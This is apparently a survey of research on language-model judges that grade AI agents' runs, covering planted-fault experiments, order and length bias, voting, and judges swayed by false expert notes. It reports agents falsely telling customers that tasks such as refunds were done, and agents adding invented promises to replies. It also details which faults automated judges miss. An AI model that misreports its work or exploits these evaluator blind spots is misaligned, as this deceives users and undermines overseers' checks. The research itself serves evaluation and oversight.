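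None of the evaluators did well on policy compliance. In the main comparison, all four agreed with the human labels less often than a rule that calls every run compliant, which would agree 68.8% of the time. The human annotators also found this question difficult, so the judge accounts for only part of the disagreement. All of Im's judges came from OpenAI and used similar prompts, so other models might behave differently.

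### Web agents and later benchmarks

Judges of web agents had earlier shown similar leniency. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks for success, unintended side effects and repetitive loops, and then tested 12 judges.

Precision is the share of the runs a judge passed that the experts also considered successful. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it passed were ones the experts did not consider successful. The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers had a higher precision, 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful, compared with 83.1% for the GPT-4o judge. Fixed rules can reject valid routes, so they are not always the safer choice.

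Side effects were much harder to judge than success. Experts had also marked only about 7% of the side effects that GPT-4o mini reported. More input could make a judge worse. GPT-4o mini found 59.1% of repetitive runs when given only the agent's reasoning and actions, but 16.8% when also given a screenshot and a text version of the final page.

The models in that study are now old, and later benchmarks have extended it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares five existing judging methods on 931 human-labelled runs of phone agents. Im separates task success from policy compliance, and OSWorld-Pro has labels for individual steps.

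*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also has models judge individual steps, but with three labels: the step clearly advances the task, is wrong or counterproductive, or is reasonable but has little effect. With the third label, a judge doesn't have to penalise an agent for exploring. This could help with the kind of question that was difficult for judges in OSWorld-Pro, where a step either made progress or did not.

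### Checking the faults that judges report

A judge that names faults is more useful to a developer than one that returns only pass or fail, provided the faults are real. In *Counsel*, three judges read customer-service and data-science runs step by step, and people reviewed each step the judges had flagged. The reviewers decided whether the step contained a fault and, if so, whether the judge had explained it correctly.

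| Judge | Steps flagged | Fault at that step | Fault also explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 362 (84%) | 250 (58%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 266 (59%) | 157 (35%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 216 (87%) | 148 (60%) |

The figures are slightly lower than the 88% and 65% that *Counsel* reports for its strongest judge because they combine all the agents and tasks. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS raised 68 false alarms instead of 187 and found more real faults.

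A language-model judge and human reviewers can agree that a fault exists but disagree about what it is. Reviewers rejected Qwen3's explanation for almost a third of the real faults it flagged. A developer who followed those explanations might fix the wrong thing.

People reviewed only flagged steps, so the dataset measures precision but not recall, and the number of faults all three judges missed is unknown. The judges read the same runs, so their counts of real faults are still comparable. Qwen3 had slightly better precision than GPT-OSS with high reasoning, so comparing them by precision alone would favour Qwen3, even though it found 146 fewer real faults.

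### Agents that wrongly report success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied runs in which the agent tells the customer it has completed a task when it hasn't. For example, an agent might confirm a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Advani counted 616 of these false successes among 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight model families, or about 6% of the runs.

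Five judge models tried to distinguish false successes from real ones, using five prompts. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the benchmark's full task specification. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result for one judge prompt on a different set of runs.

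Advani argues that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent completed the task. Judges scored runs with phrases such as "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, whether or not the agent had done the work. This could also explain why Im's judge passed polite conversations that ended in the wrong database state.

A much simpler program did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It learned from labelled runs which words and word pairs tend to appear in false successes. At the same number of flags, Advani's simple detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. Unlike a judge, they need labelled runs for training.

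Advani's second test, on the app-based benchmark AppWorld, is weaker evidence against judges. The best AUROC was 0.54, but it measured how well judges' scores separated agents that wrongly claimed success from agents that honestly reported failure. Neither group had completed its task, so a judge that correctly marked every attempt as a failure, with equal confidence, would have an AUROC of 0.5.

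### Why the results differ

Judges agreed most closely with human graders in the studies that gave them the most help. A rubric or checkpoint describes what to look for in a particular run, while a policy document covers every situation and leaves the judge to work out which rules apply. For example, an airline's policy might allow customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking. A rubric for a particular run could specify that the agent must refuse to cancel because the customer booked two days ago.

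This would explain why the policy helped GPT-4.1 mini so little. But having the right answer is not always enough, since Advani's judges had the full task specification and still did badly. None of these studies tested one judge on the same runs with and without a rubric, so the size of the rubric's effect is unknown. Differences between the judge models could also account for part of the gap. Ma and colleagues combine a program that checks the final state with judges that follow rubrics, so they don't rely entirely on either approach.

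Shared rubrics also make agreement easier. The experts in *ClawTrack* scored with the same descriptions as the judge, so the kappa of 0.851 shows that both applied them similarly. If a refund rubric left out the eligibility check, the experts and the judge could agree perfectly on a high score for the faulty run.

Raw agreement depends heavily on the share of faulty runs. A judge that passes everything would agree with state-based scoring on 53% of Im's runs but on 82% of Advani's. Both sets come from tau2-bench, but Advani's agents succeeded more often. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) tests its judges only on failed runs. One judge flagged all 44 runs in one set and 24 of 29 in another. These figures measure recall but not the false-alarm rate. Mohammadi obtains that rate by also running the judge on the clean version of each faulty run.

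A judge's scores can also correlate highly with an expert's even if the judge misses every instance of a rare fault. Suppose an expert and a judge each score 1,000 steps from 0 to 1. They give identical scores on 980 steps, spread evenly over the six values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The other 20 steps are forbidden actions, which the expert scores 0 and the judge scores 1. The judge has missed every forbidden action, yet the correlation is about 0.92.

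*ClawTrack* found a correlation of 0.912 between its judge's scores and those of experts, and the judge's errors were mostly small. But the experts scored only 50 turns, and a fault that occurs in 2% of turns would appear only once, on average, in a sample of that size. The study is therefore good evidence that the judge can score ordinary steps, but it provides very little evidence about whether the judge would notice a rare and serious violation.

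### Repeatability and validity

In measurement theory, a measure is reliable if it gives the same result under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Im's judge was highly reliable, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it had little validity as a test of whether the agent had done its job correctly.

Even the judge's reliability is less impressive than it seems. Because the judge passed about 95% of runs, two readings would agree about 90% of the time by chance, and kappa is around 0.8.

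Repeating a judgement helps only with errors that vary between readings. Im's judge made the same mistake on both readings of most runs, so a third or fourth reading would have changed little. Two other ways of handling split verdicts changed agreement with the human labels by at most 1.8 percentage points.

Using several different judges can help more, but only if they make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues had four models score the same runs and found an average correlation of 0.81 between them. They take this as a sign that the rubrics, rather than the judges' own preferences, determine the scores. The agreement suggests that the rubrics are clear, but judges can follow a clear rubric and still make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* collects the runs that at least four of its five judging methods got wrong when they used the same underlying model,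 so a majority vote among the five would get all of them wrong too.

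## Experiments with planted faults: what judges fail to see

When a judge and a human grader disagree about a run, either could be wrong. Planting a fault removes most of that doubt. The experimenter copies a correct run, inserts one known fault and replays the copy so the tools respond normally to the altered calls. The judge then grades each run separately. If it flags the copy and passes the original, the fault is almost certainly the reason.

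Since the 1970s, software engineers have checked their test suites by putting bugs into working programs and counting how many the tests catch. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, applied the idea to judges of single answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo damage good answers in 22 ways, such as changing a number or removing an important fact, and people checked the altered answers. The set had 2,400 altered answers, including 516 harmless rewordings that should not affect the score. On average, five judge models failed to detect the drop in quality in more than half the cases. Sometimes a judge described the error correctly in its explanation but didn't lower the score.

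An agent's run has more places for a fault to hide, because much of what the agent does never reaches its reply.

### A support desk with exact labels

The simulated support desk behind the refund example was built for this kind of experiment. Mohammadi generated requests in six scenarios. In two of them, the customer is owed a refund, either in full or minus a restocking fee. In the other four, the agent should escalate because the refund window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to somebody else, or the shop has already paid the refund. A fixed script handles every request correctly.

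A program then plants one of six faults in a scripted run. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each fault, 400 in total. Nobody has to label the runs, because the program records which step it changed and how.

Five judges graded the set. The first was a program with eight fixed rules. The second and third were the reply-only judge and the step-checking judge from the refund example. Both used Qwen2.5 14B, which has 14 billion parameters and is small by current standards. The fourth took a majority vote over three readings by the step-checking judge. The fifth gave the step-checking instructions to an even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

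The main measure is paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

If a judge flags 40 of 50 faulty runs and 35 of the 50 clean runs they were made from, its recall is 80%, but its paired discrimination is only 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Paired discrimination is 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no clean ones, and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to the fault.

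The table gives recall, with paired discrimination in brackets for the two 14B judges.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Rule checker | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 0% | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | No | 100% | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Pays without the eligibility check | No | 100% | 74% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
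| Ignores the restocking fee and pays too much | No | 100% | 76% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0% | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

The rule checker missed every skipped policy lookup because none of its eight rules requires a lookup. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's exact sequence. It caught all 50 of these faults without flagging a clean run. But when a language model, rather than the script, handled the requests, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

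### Recall without detection

Four of the six faults do not change the reply, and for these the reply-only judge always gave the faulty run and its clean original the same verdict. It therefore detected none of these faults, yet its recall on them ranged from 34% to 76%.

The judge raised these flags because it flagged certain replies whether or not anything was wrong. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs in which the agent correctly paid a refund, 10 of the 16 in which the shop had already paid, and none of the other 50. The program can plant a missing eligibility check or a wrong amount only where a refund is due, and the judge flagged most of those replies even when nothing was wrong, so its recall on these two faults was about 75%. Recall on the other two faults, which can occur in any scenario, was 34%, almost the same as the judge's overall false-alarm rate of 33%.

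Grouping faults by their consequences can also be misleading. The reply-only judge's paired discrimination was 0.39 for faults that led to a wrong outcome and 0.05 for those that did not, and all of the discrimination came from the two faults that alter the reply. The flag rates alone, 84% for the first group and 45% for the second, might make the judge seem good at catching serious faults.

In October 2026 Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero. A developer who tracked only recall would have seen it drop by up to 54 percentage points, although the judge did not detect these faults in either run.

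### What the step-checking judge missed

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, though with so few clean runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. Of the faults it detected, 209 were things the agent had done rather than failed to do, and the judge named the right step for all of them. It was worse at identifying the type of fault, and was wrong in 74 of its 257 detections. For example, it classified 35 of the 50 invented product codes as a wrong choice of tool, which is a defensible reading.

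The judge's one serious weakness was in detecting invented promises. The program added one of four sentences to an otherwise correct reply. The judge flagged a sentence about a €10 voucher all 8 times it appeared, but it flagged the other three just once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the record. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

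The judge's prompt covered this fault. It listed unsupported claims among the possible faults and included a procedure that required the agent to assert only what the tool results supported. In at least 39 of the 41 misses, the judge discussed the reply in its explanation, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. The test used only four sentences, so the 18% recall mostly reflects how often the voucher came up and is a poor estimate of the judge's recall on false promises in general.

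### Changing the input and the instructions separately

The reply-only and step-checking judges differed in both their instructions and what they read. To separate the two effects, Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations of instructions and reading material with the same 14B model. This test included 41 additional clean originals, so every faulty run could be compared with its original.

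| Judge reads | Judge is told to | False alarms | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Assess the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Every step | Assess the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When a fault did not appear in the reply, the instructions affected only the judge that could see the steps. When told to assess only the reply, that judge still flagged all 100 runs with a missing check or a wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 skipped policy lookups.

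Directing the judge's attention to the reply did little to help it detect invented promises. Paired discrimination on them was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the judge told to check each step, and the difference could be due to chance. Mohammadi suggests not assuming that a judge of trajectories also checks the final reply against the evidence. A separate check of the reply might work better, but the experiment didn't include one.

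### The same test on medical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) repeated the design with more and larger judges. The agents work in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital records system where they look up laboratory results and order drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri planted 416 faults in 193 correct runs. Of these runs, 137 came from real agents and the rest from a script. The six judges were openly available models with 8 to 120 billion parameters.

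Again, judges that saw only the final answer had a paired discrimination of about zero on faults that didn't change that answer, and they flagged 56% of correct runs. Showing them what the records system returned, as well as the agent's tool calls, raised discrimination by 0.39. Discrimination reached 0.75 when they saw the full trajectory.

Adding the agent's written reasoning did not help overall. It lowered discrimination by 0.18 for misreported values, where the agent cites a figure that contradicts the record, perhaps because the reasoning can repeat the wrong figure.

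The next table shows how often each grader caught each fault. The benchmark's own grader compares results with reference answers and checks the orders the agent placed. Ghafouri's rule checker looks at the steps and needs no reference answers.

| Planted fault | Runs | Benchmark grader | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
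| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |

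The graders have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them. Together, the rule checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the faults without using any reference answers. The experiment can't fully measure how many false alarms this combination raises, because Ghafouri chose the clean runs partly because they had passed the rule checker.

The judges had the most trouble catching misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe, and nine of the explanations mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. Doddapaneni's and Mohammadi's judges also sometimes described an error and then excused it. In these cases the judge already had the evidence it needed, so showing it more of the run might not help.

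A specialist model was no safer. MedGemma, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

### Why omissions can be hard to notice

The judges had 95% recall on skipped laboratory checks, but their paired discrimination for this fault was no higher than 0.74. They must therefore also have flagged at least a fifth of the clean originals, in which the agent had made the check.

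*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied omissions more closely, in clinical notes instead of agent runs. A judge read the transcript of a consultation and a note about it. Fox and colleagues measured how often the judge scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw; guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, judges did this 79% to 94% of the time when the flawed note contained added or altered information, and 50% to 63% of the time when it left something out.

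Fox and colleagues argue that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check, since an omission leaves no text to examine. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not solve the problem. The model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this procedure flagged 25% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. A cheaper version, which did everything in a single prompt, flagged 37% and 6.2%, so both versions still missed most omissions.

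This may explain why Mohammadi's step-checking judge never missed a skipped eligibility check. The procedure in its prompt was already a list of required steps, so the judge only had to look for each one. A judge without one would probably do worse, and many agents do work that has no written procedure.

### Wrong arguments, undefined tools and padded runs

Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught every invented product code, but the lookup returned an error each time, which gave the judge a clue. A wrong but valid argument produces no error. In Ghafouri's wrong-patient fault, for example, the agent uses another real patient's number and the call succeeds. The judges still caught 98% of these faults, probably because they could compare the number with the rest of the run.

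KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, offers a broader set of tests for pairwise judges. The software takes a good reference trajectory and damages it in one of nine ways:

- change the value of one argument
- remove a required argument
- add a meaningless argument
- replace a tool's name with that of another tool from the same run
- insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- remove an intermediate step
- alter the result that a tool returned
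- cut the run off halfway
- add redundant, repeated steps at the end

The judge sees the original and the damaged run in both orders and picks one as better. KC calls a failure to notice wrong values "argument blindness" and measures it by how often the judge prefers the original when the other run has a changed or missing argument. KC measures "hallucination blindness" with a similar rate, using only runs with a made-up tool. Trajectory-length bias is the share of padded runs that the judge prefers to the shorter original.

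KC defines these measures but reports results only for text answers graded by one small judge, Qwen2.5 7B. That judge preferred a padded answer to the original 7.5% of the time in English and 25% of the time in Hindi, with only ten reference answers in each language. We can't apply these figures to trajectories.

The tests also assume that every change makes a run worse, which isn't always true. Removing an intermediate step could improve a run if the step was unnecessary. An altered tool result is a fault in the record or the tool, and the agent may have responded sensibly to the original result.

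*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that judges reward extra activity. In its benchmark, judges compare pairs of trajectories, most of them from ordinary agent runs and the rest with planted errors. When a request needed no tools, judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary calls to one that simply answered, a pattern the team calls "effort bias". They also tended to reward an agent for retrying after an error, even if it repeated the same failed call. Both findings come from reading examples of judges' mistakes, so they show that the preference exists but not how common it is.

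### Why voting helps so little

Mohammadi's majority vote combined three readings by the same 14B model, with some randomness in each. This raised the time per run from about 10 to 30 seconds and brought no measurable improvement. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, including 32 that none of the three readings had flagged. Flagging a run whenever at least one reading did would have raised recall on this fault from 16% to 36%, but it would also have raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%.

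Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the mistakes of different models overlap, using nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

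effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On this set the panel was 72.0% accurate and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel.

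These were short text questions, but results elsewhere are similar. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, the best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. On Ghafouri's medical runs, combining six judges raised paired discrimination to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge.

Majority voting can even make a shared weakness worse, because when most judges miss a fault, they outvote the few that catch it. The average medical judge caught 49% of misreported values, but a majority vote caught only 35%.

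### When faults are rare

When 5% of runs are faulty, the reply-only judge's precision is only 9% because it flags so many clean runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 would contain a fault, and the judge would flag about 31 of them (61% overall recall). It would also flag about 314 of the 950 clean runs (a 33% false-alarm rate), so only 31 of its 345 flags would be right.

If the step-checking judge's true false-alarm rate were zero, as observed, every run it flagged would be faulty. If the true rate were 3.6%, the upper end of the plausible range, it would flag about 43 faulty runs and 34 clean ones, and only 55% of its flags would be right.

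When most runs in a test set are faulty, a judge that flags nearly everything can look accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest judge, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, and about 75% of its flags were right simply because 75% of the runs were faulty. Its paired discrimination was slightly below zero. It still named the correct step for 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its output contained some information about where the fault was, even though its verdict contained almost none about whether a run was faulty. Because only one prompt was used, the results can't show whether the model or the instructions caused the poor verdicts.

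When faults are rare, a judge's precision depends mostly on its false alarms, so paired discrimination alone isn't enough to choose a judge. If 5% of runs were faulty, 63% of the flags from Ghafouri's strongest judge would be right. The gpt-oss 20B judge had lower discrimination (0.69 versus 0.81), but it flagged only 1% of correct runs. By the same calculation, about 79% of its flags would be right, although it would miss 29% of the faults.

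### Larger judges and agents' own mistakes

Mohammadi's exact figures come from two small models and one simulated support desk, where a correct run takes six steps. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also struggled as judges in *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which plants faults in the runs and reports of research agents. Each judge scored the original and the damaged version separately and succeeded only if the original got the higher score. The best success rates were 46% for faults in reasoning, 55% for faults in tool use and 48% for faults in the final report.

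A tie counts as a failure here, so a rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a judge did worse than guessing. One small flaw in a long run may not change a score on a coarse scale. Judges did considerably better when they judged single steps instead of whole runs. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 went from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24% to 55%. These judges also had no fixed procedure to check the run against, which makes the task harder than Mohammadi's.

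Planted faults can also be easier to notice than real ones. When Mohammadi's program makes the agent refund too much, the reply still states the correct amount, so the step-checking judge has two clues. A real agent stated the amount it had paid in all 20 refund replies. Apollo Research (2026) tries to make its tests more realistic by planting faults in real coding sessions and discarding results that look implausible. Even so, its judges check for a kind of failure specified in advance, which a judge in ordinary use usually could not do.

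Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 support requests to see what an agent does wrong when no faults are planted. The rule checker and an outcome check found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same series of tests. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. The planted version always ends with a message that the agent is still looking into the matter, which makes the missing work much more obvious.

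The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the checks, while the step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47. With so few runs, neither judge is clearly better on these mistakes. The same model was also both agent and judge. The rule checker can't detect two of the six fault types, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

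*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates depend on the trajectories it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. A developer who replaces the agent would therefore have to retest the judge, even if the judge has not changed.

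## Experiments on order, length and misleading cues

Some experiments plant a fault in the work to see whether the verdict changes. Others keep the work the same and change only how it is presented or the information given to the judge about it beforehand. In these experiments, the verdict should stay the same. If it changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

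### Swapping the order

The simplest change to a pairwise comparison is to swap the order of the two answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this with 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and measured flip rate and position bias. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. Position bias is the gap between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the answer shown first.

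Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. If it always picks the answer shown first on those pairs, first answers win 60% of all readings, a position bias of 10 points. If it picks the answer shown first on ten of them and the answer shown second on the other ten, its position bias is zero, but its flip rate is still 20%.

In spring 2026, position bias on MT-Bench, the chat comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' study, ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4 showed more bias than the older GPT-4o (8.3 points versus 4.5), so newer models were not always better. The median flip rate among the 16 judges for which it was measured was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a set with objectively correct answers.

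Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, yet its test-retest reliability was 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time.

The direction of position bias can depend on where the prompt places the source text. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges choose between summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Forced to pick a winner, the judges changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs when the summaries swapped places. The article appeared either above or below the summaries, and in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judges tended to favour the summary next to it. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. With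 the article at the bottom, the figures were 7% and 26%.

A judge can also show little position bias on one task and a lot on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped. In both orders, it chose whichever summary came second for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for only one. Developers therefore need to test a judge with the prompt and material they intend to use.

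### What swapping corrects

The usual remedy is to show the judge the two answers in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and otherwise record a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and prevents either position from having an advantage, but it does not determine which answer is better.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured how swapping the order of the answers affects agreement with reference labels. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 63.5% to 68.2%, with smaller gains for the other four judges. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has only superficial appeal, swapping lowered agreement for all five judges. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3% because ties replaced some correct verdicts.

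Letting the judge itself declare a tie had mixed results in Zarei and colleagues' study. Adding that option to an overall comparison increased inconsistency in six of eight settings, partly because judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The option worked better when judges first wrote an analysis of each summary and then compared the summaries on separate criteria. In that setup, inconsistency fell by 44% to 65%, but the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Most of the rest were ties in both orders, and the study had no human labels against which to check them.

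### Length and formatting

Length is harder to isolate, because a longer answer may also be better. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which a judge picked a winner. After they had the models revise their summaries to a fixed share of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. Length probably explains most of that drop, although the revisions may also have changed the content.

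Soumik separated length from quality more directly. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's score is a difference of only six pairs, so it is uncertain whether Claude prefers shorter answers. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of a complete one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

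Norman and colleagues seem to contradict this. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, including the three Llama and Gemini models that clearly favoured padding in Soumik's test. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, and those differences can hide a preference that appears when the content is the same. Norman and colleagues also used a single prompt and switched off the models' built-in reasoning.

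Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Given identical content, all five judges preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose, with scores from 0.10 to 0.76. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Swapping the order of the answers does little to correct a judge's preference for long or formatted ones, since the judge can choose them in both positions. KC expects judges to favour longer trajectories too, but these measurements all come from written answers.

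### Judges that can check for themselves

A judge that reads only a transcript cannot verify much of what the transcript reports. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), Zhuge and colleagues proposed using an agent as the judge, so that it can run code, query databases and inspect the files left by the graded agent. Such a judge could check the database in Advani's example and find that the $686 refund was missing.

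*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of evidence that a transcript may lack, the state of the environment, such as the contents of a file, and outside knowledge, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. The survey compared five agent judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, but those benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers, where there may be little for a tool to check. *AJ-Bench* (2026) was designed for judges that interact with the environment.

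Adding steps to a judge doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found that a three-stage judge was 87.6% accurate on runs by phone agents, while a simple prompt was 90.8% accurate and used a twentieth of the tokens. But the three-stage judge only processed the recorded screenshots in more detail, so the result is not evidence against gathering new information.

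### A false note from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools protect a judge from a misleading hint. In one run, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted the records, checked the required fields and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99.

The researchers then told the judge that a domain expert had verified that the agent did not succeed. The judge queried the database and again found all 200 records. It wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates the migration was completed successfully", but deferred to the expert and failed the run with a confidence of 0.7.

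The main experiment used about 980 runs on database, file, web-search, command-line and coding tasks. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts. Each of four judges graded every run three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then graded the run three more times with a note from a supposed expert who had reached the opposite verdict.

The table shows the percentage of initially correct verdicts that the note overturned. The last column pools the counts from all five sets.

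| Judge | Database | Files | Web search | Command line | SWE-bench Verified | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 39 | 37 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 | 29 | 6 | 14 | 36 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77 | 57 | 14 | 33 | 12 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 10 | 27 | 18 | 3 | 11 |

The highest figure, 77%, is based on only 47 verdicts (36 of 47), so it is less precise than the SWE-bench figures, which are each based on about 400. Sonnet 4.6 also produced the runs in the command-line and SWE-bench sets, which may have affected its rates on those sets.

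Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note, at 76.3%. If a false note were added to every case it had judged correctly, its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges. The same change would lower Sonnet's accuracy from 74.7% to 66.8%.

When the note came from someone who admitted to only skimming the run and thought the agent "might not" have finished, it overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts across the judges and task sets, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some of that 11% could be ordinary variation, because a narrow majority for the correct verdict might flip when the judge reads the run three more times, even without a note.

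On four of the five sets, notes that wrongly reported failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that wrongly reported success. For web searches, the rates were 53% and 14%. SWE-bench Verified was the exception, at 21% and 36%.

Brown and colleagues tested which features of a note sway a judge. They asked Sonnet 4.6 to mark the types of error in failed runs, then measured what share of the remaining types it added after reading a note that listed them all. It added 80% when the note attributed the list to a domain expert, compared with 38% when the note attributed it to an earlier model judge. In another version of the note, changing "definitely" to "possibly" reduced the share from 62% to 22%. The effect was also much smaller when the note asked the judge to check for the errors without asserting that they were there. An agent's own account of its work can also sway a judge.

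### Why evidence was not enough

Tools give a judge access to evidence, but the judge still decides what to inspect and how to weigh the results. In the database migration case, the judge had the decisive facts but weighed them badly and reached a verdict that contradicted them.

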